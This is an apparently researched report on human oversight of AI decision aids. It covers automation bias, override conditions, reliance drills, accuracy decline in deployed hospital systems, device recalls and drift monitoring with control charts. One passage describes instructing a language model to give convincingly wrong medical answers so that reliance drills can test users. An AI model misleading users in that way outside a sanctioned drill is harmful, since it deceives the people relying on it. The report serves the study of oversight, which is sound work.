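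In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected them. But the task was so hard that the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, which left little room for their accuracy to fall. A physician who replaced their own wrong guess with the AI's wrong answer would score the same as one who kept that guess.

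Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that expertise helps. But a student who ignored the AI and couldn't solve the few cases it got wrong would also count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects skill at the task.

The written explanations did have one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A physician who recognizes when they may be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test, though the experiment did not allow either. When the AI was wrong, the explanations made lay people's confidence match their accuracy less well.

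### Insight into the process or into the algorithm

The explanations in these experiments were about the reasons for an output. Bye borrows a distinction from Skraaning and Jamieson between "seeing-into" transparency, which explains the automation itself, and "seeing-through" transparency, which explains its function or use. He does not expect seeing-into transparency from AI because its inner workings are a black box, but he thinks seeing-through transparency may be possible.

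A "seeing-into" display might show the driller that the pressure estimate depended 40% on drilling speed and 30% on gas readings, which is hard to check against the well. A "seeing-through" display could state that the current mud should hold back the fluid in the rock, so the flow out of the well should match the flow in. If more comes out, the driller can see that the recommendation may be wrong. Showing what the AI system is doing to the process, such as opening a valve further every hour, could also reveal a problem while there is still room to correct it.

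Markussen and colleagues likewise hold that understanding the process usually matters more than understanding how the AI works. The experiments partly support this. Heat maps and written reasons did not help lay people recognise wrong predictions, and medical students appeared to rely on the AI more than physicians did. But knowledge of the process was not enough for many students in the capsule experiment.

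Insight into an algorithm can mean knowing how it calculates or knowing when it tends to fail. The traffic light gave physicians only the second kind of information, with no new medical facts, and their scores improved. A driller who knows that the training data contained no wells in this kind of rock has a reason to be careful before gas enters the well and shows on the instruments. Markussen and colleagues are probably right that drillers do not need to study neural networks, but knowing the system's weak spots may be nearly as useful as knowing the well. Researchers could compare the two by giving one group of drillers extra practice with kicks and another group practice with the system's typical errors, then counting the misses and false doubts in each group.

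### Judging before seeing the advice

An operator who judges a case before seeing the AI's advice has something independent to compare it with. Xu and colleagues tested this in both their experiments. Half the participants judged each image on their own and then saw the AI's suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion first and later reconsidered their answer with the suggestion hidden.

Seeing the suggestion first made no clear difference to final accuracy. The results are consistent with a difference of up to about 3 percentage points for lay people and up to 9 points for physicians, whose result is much less certain. Seeing the suggestion first appeared to increase the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points but was not statistically significant. Among physicians, it was largest, at 19 points, for those who saw written explanations.

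Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for letting clinicians judge first, but that is too strong because final accuracy was equal. They also report that both groups did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its suggestion first. If overall accuracy was the same, participants who saw the suggestion first probably did slightly better when the AI was right. Judging first may therefore reduce misses but increase false doubt, which could still be worthwhile where misses are much more harmful.

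People who commit to an answer before seeing automated advice can still be misled by it. In controlled studies that Stein reviews, clinicians changed a correct first answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing the advice.

The driller also needs a way to settle disagreements with the AI. If the driller's own estimates are wrong one time in ten, they will conflict with about 99 of the 990 correct recommendations and at most all 10 of the wrong ones. Fewer than one conflict in ten would then come from an AI error, so a driller who always trusted their own estimate would often doubt correct recommendations. It is better to treat a conflict as a reason to make another measurement. Because this takes time, a company might ask for a first judgement only before important decisions, such as drilling into a new layer.

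### When the operator is too slow

An operator can notice an error and still fail to prevent an accident. Johnsen and Park (2025) observe in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that an operator in a crisis can take 10 minutes to notice what is happening, understand it and act correctly. They draw on accidents, published research and discussions with experts, so the figure is a rough guide and will differ between tasks.

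Suppose a driller needs 4 minutes to notice that the return flow is too high, 5 minutes to work out that gas is entering the well, and 3 minutes to stop the pumps and close the well. The total is 12 minutes. If the well becomes dangerous after 10 minutes, the driller is too late, even with a miss rate of zero.

An alarm with its own flow sensor might cut detection time to 1 minute and the total to 9. Response times vary, so the driller would sometimes be late even though 9 minutes is within the limit. If the total follows a bell curve around 9 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, the driller is late 31% of the time. If the driller also misses 10% of errors, he or she fails to act in time on 38% of them, and the risk reduction factor is only 2.6.

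To be late only one time in ten, the driller would have to average about 7.4 minutes. Even then, the combined failure rate would be 19%, which gives a factor of 5.3. An analyst who claims a factor of 10 therefore needs evidence about speed as well as detection. The company can collect this evidence by timing each step in a simulator, including looking for the right screen or phoning for permission.

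A more sensitive alarm detects problems sooner but also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. Each false alarm interrupts drilling if the crew has to stop every time, and a crew that learns to ignore the alarm may lose the time gained by faster detection.

Operators can also run short of time because they have many outputs to review. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 experts in computer science or psychology to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Participants felt better about approaches such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops explored what people needed and did not measure how many errors they caught. Selective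 checking, like flagging, risks drawing attention away from errors outside the selected group.

### An override that works

Faas and colleagues describe four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight. The person must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. A driller who recognises a kick but must wait for the shore office's approval lacks the power to intervene, and one at the end of an exhausting night shift may not be in a fit state to act.

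Being able to intervene helps little if there is no safe state to move the process into. A driller can stop the pumps and close the well, but a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, and the rig from the earlier example drifts if all its thrusters are off. In such cases the operator needs another way to continue, such as manual control or a simpler automatic controller that does not depend on the AI system.

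The operator must also still be able to reach a safe state after taking over. Suppose an AI controller compensates for a slow leak by gradually opening a supply valve. The tank level stays normal, so nobody intervenes until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. An operator who takes over then cannot increase the supply any further. Displaying the valve position, with a warning at 80% open, would allow an earlier override but also cause some needless ones.

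Taking over also requires manual skill. Johnsen and Park cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators need more training for rare interventions as automation increases. Bye is also concerned about a new generation of operators who have only ever monitored. The capsule experiment found a weak sign of lost skill within hours. Regular periods of manual control could keep operators in practice, although this would make control less precise in some processes.

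Operators who know how to override may also hesitate because of the consequences for themselves. As calculated earlier, complaints about needless overrides can lead an operator to miss many more errors, even if their skill is unchanged.

Aviation tries to avoid this through a "just culture." In Johnsen and Park's description, front-line staff are not punished for decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations are still unacceptable. For the driller, a reasonable stop would count as doing the job, even if the well turns out to be fine.

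In experiments that Stein reviews, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, but having to follow a procedure did not reduce errors in the same way. Teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. A company that asks two people to check each recommendation may gain little unless each is clearly responsible for checking it.

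### Practising on planted errors

Asking operators whether they would override an AI system is a poor way to find out. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had previously said they would not. A company therefore has to observe how operators behave when the advice is wrong.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose running drills at work in which an investigator secretly makes an AI system's output worse and watches whether the user follows it. The user passes by recognising and rejecting the mistake. The aim is to find people who follow AI advice on problems they would solve better alone. They compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their staff to test whether they click on dangerous links.

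To set up a drill, the investigator chooses an error that is serious but not too obvious and decides where the drill can be run safely. The investigator can create the error by editing an output by hand or by instructing a language model to give a convincing wrong answer. In one demonstration, GPT-4o Mini attributed a heart sound to the wrong disease when instructed to mislead the user, although it typically gave the correct answer without that instruction. After the drill, the investigator checks that it has done no harm and helps users who failed, first with a simple warning and then with further training if needed.

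A surprise drill during normal work gives the most realistic result but may cause a real accident. Hunter and colleagues would keep drills out of medical emergencies and confine them to a separate training environment in fields such as the control of nuclear weapons. The same caution applies when a driller is about to enter a new layer. Hunter and colleagues also warn that staff may become anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice.

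An operator who rejects every output would pass any drill that contains only errors. A company could prevent this by including correct outputs in the drill and scoring both wrong outputs accepted and correct outputs rejected. It would also need to know how well the operator does without AI, because an operator who could not have solved the problem alone needs different training from one who followed the AI too readily.

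Drills would also make the miss rate easier to measure. A company could plant enough errors in a few days of simulator training, rather than wait through thousands of recommendations for them to occur naturally. However, operators who expect a test will probably be more alert than usual.

Bye goes further and suggests, as a "wild idea", that a system based on a language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay active. In signal detection terms, more frequent errors would give operators a reason to doubt the advice sooner.

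Planting errors would be dangerous in live operation because operators would miss some of them. Suppose operators miss 4 of the 10 natural errors in 1,000 recommendations. The company then replaces 100 of the correct recommendations with bad ones, and the operators become so alert that they miss only 5% of all errors. They now miss 5.5 errors, of which 0.5 are natural and 5 are planted. Unless something reveals the planted errors before anyone acts on them, the operation is less safe than before. Operators may also start to doubt good advice more often. Bye himself says the idea may be too wild, and a simulator would be the obvious place to try it.

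Letting operators experience failures in training is better supported than either proposal. The capsule result supports it, and Stein's review reports that in aviation, training with deliberate failures works better than warnings alone but does not remove automation bias.

Hunter and colleagues propose their drills but do not report a trial of them. The capsule result covers a single session, so it cannot show whether one failure in training still makes an operator more careful after six months of correct advice. A company could find out by repeating the drill at different intervals for different crews and recording how often each crew misses wrong advice and how often it doubts correct advice.

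## Studies of deployed systems: changes in accuracy and in human skill

Researchers have to observe AI systems in service to learn how accurate they are after two years of use and how well their users then work without them. Drills can test whether a crew catches a planted error, but they can't answer these questions. Researchers who study systems in service see real conditions and real error rates, but they seldom control who uses the system, what else changes in the meantime, or whether anyone records the correct answer.

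The studies of deployed systems below all come from medicine. Hospitals treat thousands of patients with the same condition and usually record the outcomes, whereas a rig may go months without a kick. The percentages therefore don't apply to drilling, but many of the problems in measuring them do.

### Four hospital systems over two years

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they entered service. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time, so any change in accuracy had to come from the conditions in which the systems were used.

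One measure of accuracy was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who later has the predicted problem gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The other measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

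| What the system predicts | AUROC before release | First 6 months | Later | Slope before release | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

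The outpatient system's ranking was nearly stable, and its small decline could be due to chance. The scan system's ranking declined the most, with the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rising from 14% to 21%. Calibration got worse in all four systems, and in the first two it got worse long before the ranking declined much.

To see what this means on a ward, take the deterioration system's later slope of 0.71 and its intercept of −0.36, a second calibration figure. If both describe one fitted line, then

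log odds of deterioration = −0.36 + 0.71 × log odds of the prediction

A predicted risk of 80% then corresponds to a real risk of about 65%, and a predicted risk of 10% to about 13%. A ward that reviews everyone with a score above 10% would miss some patients it used to review, although the system still ranks patients almost as well as before. Developers can correct this kind of error by rescaling the scores, but rescaling does not help when the ranking gets worse.

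Calibration declined most when more of the models' inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late. The decline had little connection with changes in the patients' age, sex and similar characteristics. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a model can become less accurate because staff enter data differently, even if the patients stay much the same.

Part of the first drop after release may not be a real decline. All four systems had passed their acceptance tests, and a system that passes partly by luck tends to do slightly worse next time. Luck in the tests can't explain why the decline continued after six months.

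The choice of systems also affects Kopanitsa's results. The study left out any system that developers retrained or adjusted during the period, so it shows how models age without maintenance, which makes AI systems look worse than they are in practice. It also required enough data from service, which makes them look better because it would exclude a system so poor that the hospital soon switched it off.

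Before studies of this kind, the best-known figures on ageing models came from stored data. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) used datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather to test how the performance of four standard types of model changed with time since training. Performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, according to *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026). That review warns against reading the figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse. The 128 results are also not fully independent, because models tested on the same changing dataset are likely to decline together.

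### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that supplies software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff of patients who may be developing it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

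*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that, at the standard alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays, or 70 in every 1,000. The model would flag about 23 of those 70 patients, leaving staff to find the other 47 without its help, and would also flag about 170 patients who did not have sepsis.

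The study compared a developer's figure with a hospital's, not an earlier year with a later one, so it doesn't show that the AI system got worse in use, although people often cite it as an example of that. The model may have been this weak at the hospital from its first day. A hospital needs different remedies for a poor fit and a decline. It can discover a poor fit by testing the system on its own patients before switching it on, but it has to test again later to discover a decline.

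The gap also depends on what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise. A hospital adds those codes for cases that its staff recognised. If a doctor never noticed a patient's sepsis, a test based on billing codes may score the model as correct for not raising an alert.

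The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order can be correct without giving the doctor any new information.

Even with a good definition, the record can't show what would have happened without the alert. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient gets treatment in time, the record may show a false alarm. The same problem arises with pumps that crews replace before they can fail. An alert can also cause the outcome it predicts. The deterioration system in the table predicts transfers to intensive care, and staff may transfer a patient because of a high score.

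### What the new version changed

Later studies confirmed that the original model was weak on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three of them, covering more than 900,000 patients or stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied far more between hospitals than chance could explain.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and developers can adjust it to each hospital's records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at four US health systems, where the old version kept running silently in the background. Both versions scored the same 227,091 patient visits, so changes in the patients or in hospital practice can't explain the difference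 between them.

The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. If each hospital sets the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version flags roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for every patient who has it, compared with about six to thirteen for the old version. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the new model type and how much from the local adjustment.

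Local checks were still necessary after the improvement. Catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The comparison also left out patients who had sepsis within the first hour and no blood count yet, so it doesn't measure how well either version does on the earliest cases. The excluded patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

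Measured accuracy also depends on the unit of measurement. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay but only 0.62 per prediction. A patient can receive hundreds of predictions during one stay, and the per-stay measure counts a success if any score before the sepsis was high enough. Nurses have to deal with each alert as it comes, and counted that way, the model produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. Both figures are correct, but the per-prediction figure better describes the conditions under which staff may learn to ignore the system.

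By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the critical study.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Researchers chose to examine the Epic model because so many hospitals used it, but most AI systems are never examined this way. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) counts 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. Recall records cover all such devices, so they avoid the bias that comes from researchers choosing which systems to study. However, they include only problems that led a manufacturer to remove a device from the market or correct it, for example with a software update.

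Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 for delays or loss of function, 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical hazards. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

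Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues describe this as about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k). Under 510(k), a manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

That comparison is weaker than it seems because many AI devices are new. If manufacturers recalled the same number of devices each year after clearance, first-year recalls would make up half of all recalls after two years, but only a tenth after ten years. A group of new devices will therefore show a large share of early recalls even if nothing about them is unusual.

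The study also estimated the share of devices that remain free of recalls over time, using a method that accounts for short follow-up. The share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The chance of a first recall therefore falls from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. So recalls do come early, however one interprets the comparison with other devices.

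This pattern suggests faults that were present at release, since recalls caused mostly by drift would probably become more frequent as devices age. But a gradual loss of accuracy may never lead to a recall, because someone has to notice it first. The study also excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so its figures would not include a drifting model that the developer recalibrated through such an update.

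Many recalls of AI-enabled medical devices may have little to do with AI. If a scanner contains an AI program, for example, a recall for a faulty cable counts as a recall of an AI-enabled device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled, typically about 15 months after approval. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that consisted only of software.

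Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices with reported problems in how people used them, although the estimate is very uncertain. Such problems might arise when a hospital uses a device in a setting unlike the one its developers intended.

### AI devices beside other devices

Markussen and colleagues claim that AI systems usually need more follow-up than systems without AI. Evidence that AI devices have problems in use can't establish this, because other devices have problems too.

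The closest comparison is in Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. They sorted the recorded causes of 162 recalls of AI devices, 9,639 software-related recalls and 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices in general.

| Recorded cause | AI devices | Software-related devices | All 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|---|
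| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| A change to the product, its software or its production | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 6% | 9% |

If AI devices were much harder to maintain, changes after release should cause a larger share of their recalls. The table gives 7% for AI devices against 5% for the comparison group. That is 11 AI recalls instead of the roughly 8 expected at the 5% rate, a difference far too small to support a conclusion. Manufacturers were also still investigating 37 of the 162 AI recalls. If all 37 turned out to involve changes after release, the share would be 30%.

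The larger share of software design faults is unsurprising because AI devices depend heavily on software. The FDA has no cause category for drift or unsuitable training data, so an investigator who traced a recall to either would have to file it under a category such as "software design" or "other".

The study can compare the causes of recalls but not how often they happen. Chen and colleagues identified software-related devices by searching recall records for the word "software", so the group includes only devices that had been recalled.

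*Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of the 45,182 devices outside plastic surgery that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023. The figure for AI devices was 6.3%. This crude comparison doesn't show that AI devices are safer, because they have had less time on the market and the larger group includes implants and other products that can fail in ways a program for reading X-rays cannot.

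None of these studies compares AI devices with similar devices that do not use AI. A fair study could compare programs that read electrocardiograms using hand-written rules with programs that use machine learning, all cleared by the FDA in the same years. Researchers would follow each program for the same length of time and count the hours that manufacturers and hospitals spent checking and correcting it. They would also have to count undetected errors, because a device that nobody checks would add few hours to the total even if it were often wrong.

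Without such a study, the claim about follow-up is supported mainly by the engineering reasons given earlier. The comparison of flow models measured accuracy, not the work of maintaining a system in service.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

The skill of the people who supervise an AI system can change as well. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the live video. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

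*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

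According to the review, trends over time, the season or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop. Suppose doctors working without AI find adenomas in 38% of older patients and 18.8% of younger ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 28.4%. If doctors then reserve the AI for older patients, so that older patients make up only a fifth of the examinations done without AI, the average for those examinations falls to 22.6% even though no doctor has lost any skill.

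The researchers adjusted for other factors, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the clinics introduced AI. However, they could adjust only for factors they had recorded. Data from similar clinics that did not introduce AI would have helped, because a seasonal drop should appear there too.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a measure that is easier to record than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory test.

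| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI system helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's performance differed clearly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences among patients and among doctors. The trial showed no lasting benefit from practising with AI either.

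This trial also compares successive periods, so it has some of the same weakness as the Polish study. For example, the share of the experienced doctors' patients who came because of symptoms rose from 61% before AI to 68% after it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. All the doctors had agreed to a study of their own performance, which may have kept them attentive.

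The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a growth after AI runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish interval runs from 47% lower to 11% lower. A drop of about 15% in the odds is within both intervals, and would reduce a detection rate of 28.3% to about 25%. The Norwegian trial makes a drop as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for its own doctors, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

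A stronger study would have the same doctors work without AI on randomly chosen days, at the start and again after months of routine use. Comparing them with doctors who never received the AI would separate its effect from other changes over time.

Both studies measured what doctors find when they know the AI is off. Neither counted how often doctors overlook a growth that a running AI has failed to mark, which is the miss rate that matters for safety. A doctor whose skill is intact may still search less carefully while the AI is running, so a stable unaided detection rate doesn't prove that a hospital's doctors will catch the AI's errors.

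## How monitoring in operation works and how soon it notices a decline

The hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed became less accurate over months although nobody had changed them. A nurse or driller who sees one output at a time can't notice such a decline, so the organisation has to look for it, and even then random variation can hide it for months.

### The monitoring cycle

For the drilling adviser, a monitoring programme could have these steps:

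1. Record every output together with its inputs, the version of the model and what the driller did.
2. Find the correct answer for a random sample of outputs, including ones that nobody questioned.
3. Calculate the error rate for the whole sample and for each condition, such as each type of rock.
4. Compare the number of errors with an alarm limit set in advance.
5. If the number reaches the limit, look for the cause, which may be a sensor, the model or the way people use it.
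6. Restrict the system to conditions it still handles well, retrain it, or withdraw it.
7. Before it returns to full service, test it on cases that played no part in the repair.

Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 of its own image-processing programs more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the daily, weekly and yearly checks on these programs. The checks revealed several problems unrelated to a model's accuracy. One program's weekly runs fell to zero because the description of a type of scan had changed and the routing software no longer recognised it. A second program's runs fell to zero after changes to the technical architecture, and the hospital withdrew the program because a different model could do the job. The team traced unusually high activity on a third program to one new user who was clicking on its results by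 mistake.

A count of how often a program runs will soon show that it has stopped, but not that it has become less accurate. Specialists at Mayo Clinic already correct by hand the outlines that three programs draw of organs and other structures, so the clinic can use the corrected outlines to check the programs' accuracy. However, a specialist who starts from the AI's outline may leave some of its errors in place.

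If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a test, the test no longer shows how the model will do on new cases. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend comparing the changed system with the version it would replace, on cases that developers have never used. They also want hospitals to decide in advance what result would make them go back to the old version. Withdrawing a system can be risky if people have come to depend on it, so they advise checking the fallback first.

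### Waiting for the correct answer

The correct answer is often known only later. The drilling company may learn the true pressure in a layer only when the bit reaches it, and may never learn it if the crew stops drilling before then.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how a delay in learning the true outcomes affects when an alarm goes off. Its classifier handles 300 cases a day and gets worse over about a month. The alarm goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, has dropped by more than 5%. When outcomes were known immediately, the alarm came soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay it came several days late, and with a one-month delay no alarm came before the simulation ended. A longer simulation might have produced one, but the classifier would have kept making the extra errors until then. A delay of a year may be the most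 realistic for the mental-health outcomes in the study.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, as with the pumps that crews replace before they fail. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return without a follow-up appointment. If doctors give all 100 an appointment and this prevents half of the returns, only 30 come back. The model's precision then appears to be 30%, although it would have been 60% without the appointments.

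Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of decline. A monitor that did not account for the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect some of them and among the slowest to detect others. It was fast partly because treatment itself had lowered the measured precision, so it would also be prone to false alarms.

One remedy is to choose at random which flagged patients get the appointment. If one in four goes without it, analysts can count each of those patients four times to estimate what would have happened if no flagged patient had got it. But randomising sped up detection in only some of the simulations, and it is unacceptable when the intervention is closing a well that may be taking in gas.

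### Signals that need no correct answers

When correct answers are late or missing, companies can watch for changes that often accompany errors. One is a shift in the inputs, such as lower pressures than in the training data. But monitoring the inputs can't detect drift that changes only the correct answers, like the sand wear in the flow-meter example. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with loan data. When the researchers changed only the correct answers, every monitor based on inputs or predictions gave exactly the same reading as before, because none of them used the correct answers.

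A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm about a harmless change. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on two models that read chest X-rays. These models turn each image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and calculate their outputs from it. The researchers altered the representation in six ways that left every output practically unchanged. A monitor of the representation raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor of the outputs never did.

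Badea and colleagues also made 30 changes to the images themselves, such as blurring or darkening them. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. A higher alarm rate isn't necessarily better, since some alarms went off when the model had not become less accurate. The average shift in predicted probabilities was the best guide to one measure of error, but the representation was a better guide to two others. Both models had failed the study's minimum standard for accuracy, so these percentages are weak evidence of performance in a hospital.

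A fall in a model's average confidence can also be a sign that its accuracy is declining. But a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, as shown earlier, so steady confidence is weak evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen.

Comparing the system with a second model works only if the two make different mistakes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that uses disagreement between models and aims to ignore harmless changes, but its detection rate varied noticeably between repeated runs. Abou Mrad and colleagues report a more worrying result from an evaluation in which other language models graded AI advice on children's health. The graders agreed with one another more than with physicians. When told to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

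A physical measurement is usually a better comparison for the driller. If the measured pressure is repeatedly above the estimate, something is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show whether the model or the sensor is at fault. If the model uses the same sensor, there may be no difference.

### What the override rate can hide

The override rate is attractive because the system can record it automatically. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides among the practical warning signs. A low or falling rate is much harder to interpret. The table shows a hypothetical system that produces 1,000 outputs a month.

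| | Wrong outputs | Caught | Correct outputs rejected | Total overrides | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| The model improves | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| The operators become less watchful | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Overrides fall from 12 to 8 in both cases, but missed errors halve in one and triple in the other. A manager who saw only the override rate might conclude that the AI had improved when operators were missing more errors.

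The record of which outputs users accept or override may be unreliable. At Mayo Clinic, radiologists can view and use a result without formally accepting it, and a new user's mistaken clicks counted as real decisions. A company therefore has to check a sample of accepted outputs before it treats a falling override rate as a sign of improvement.

### Control charts and a doubled error rate

Once a company has some correct answers, it needs to decide how many errors are too many. A control chart plots a count or an average over time, with limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. Factories have long used such charts to monitor production.

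Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs a month and the company checks a random 200. At an error rate of 1%, it expects to find 2 errors. If errors are rare and independent, and λ is the expected number, the chance of finding exactly k errors is approximately

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The company sets the alarm at six or more errors. With λ = 2, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.7% a month, or one every five years on average. If the error rate doubles to 2%, then λ = 4 and the chance of an alarm rises to only about 21% a month. The average delay is 1 divided by that chance, or nearly five months. In almost a quarter of cases, there would still be no alarm after half a year.

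The company could set the alarm at five errors instead. This shortens the average delay to 2.7 months, but false alarms then come every 19 months. Checking more outputs shortens the delay without this penalty:

| Outputs checked a month | Alarm at | False alarms, chance a month | Chance a month of catching the doubling | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 errors | 1.9% | 14% | 7.0 months |
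| 200 | 6 errors | 1.7% | 21% | 4.7 months |
| 400 | 9 errors | 2.1% | 41% | 2.5 months |
| 800 | 15 errors | 1.7% | 63% | 1.6 months |

These delays apply if the correct answers are available by the end of each month. If the answers arrive three months later, every figure in the last column increases by three months.

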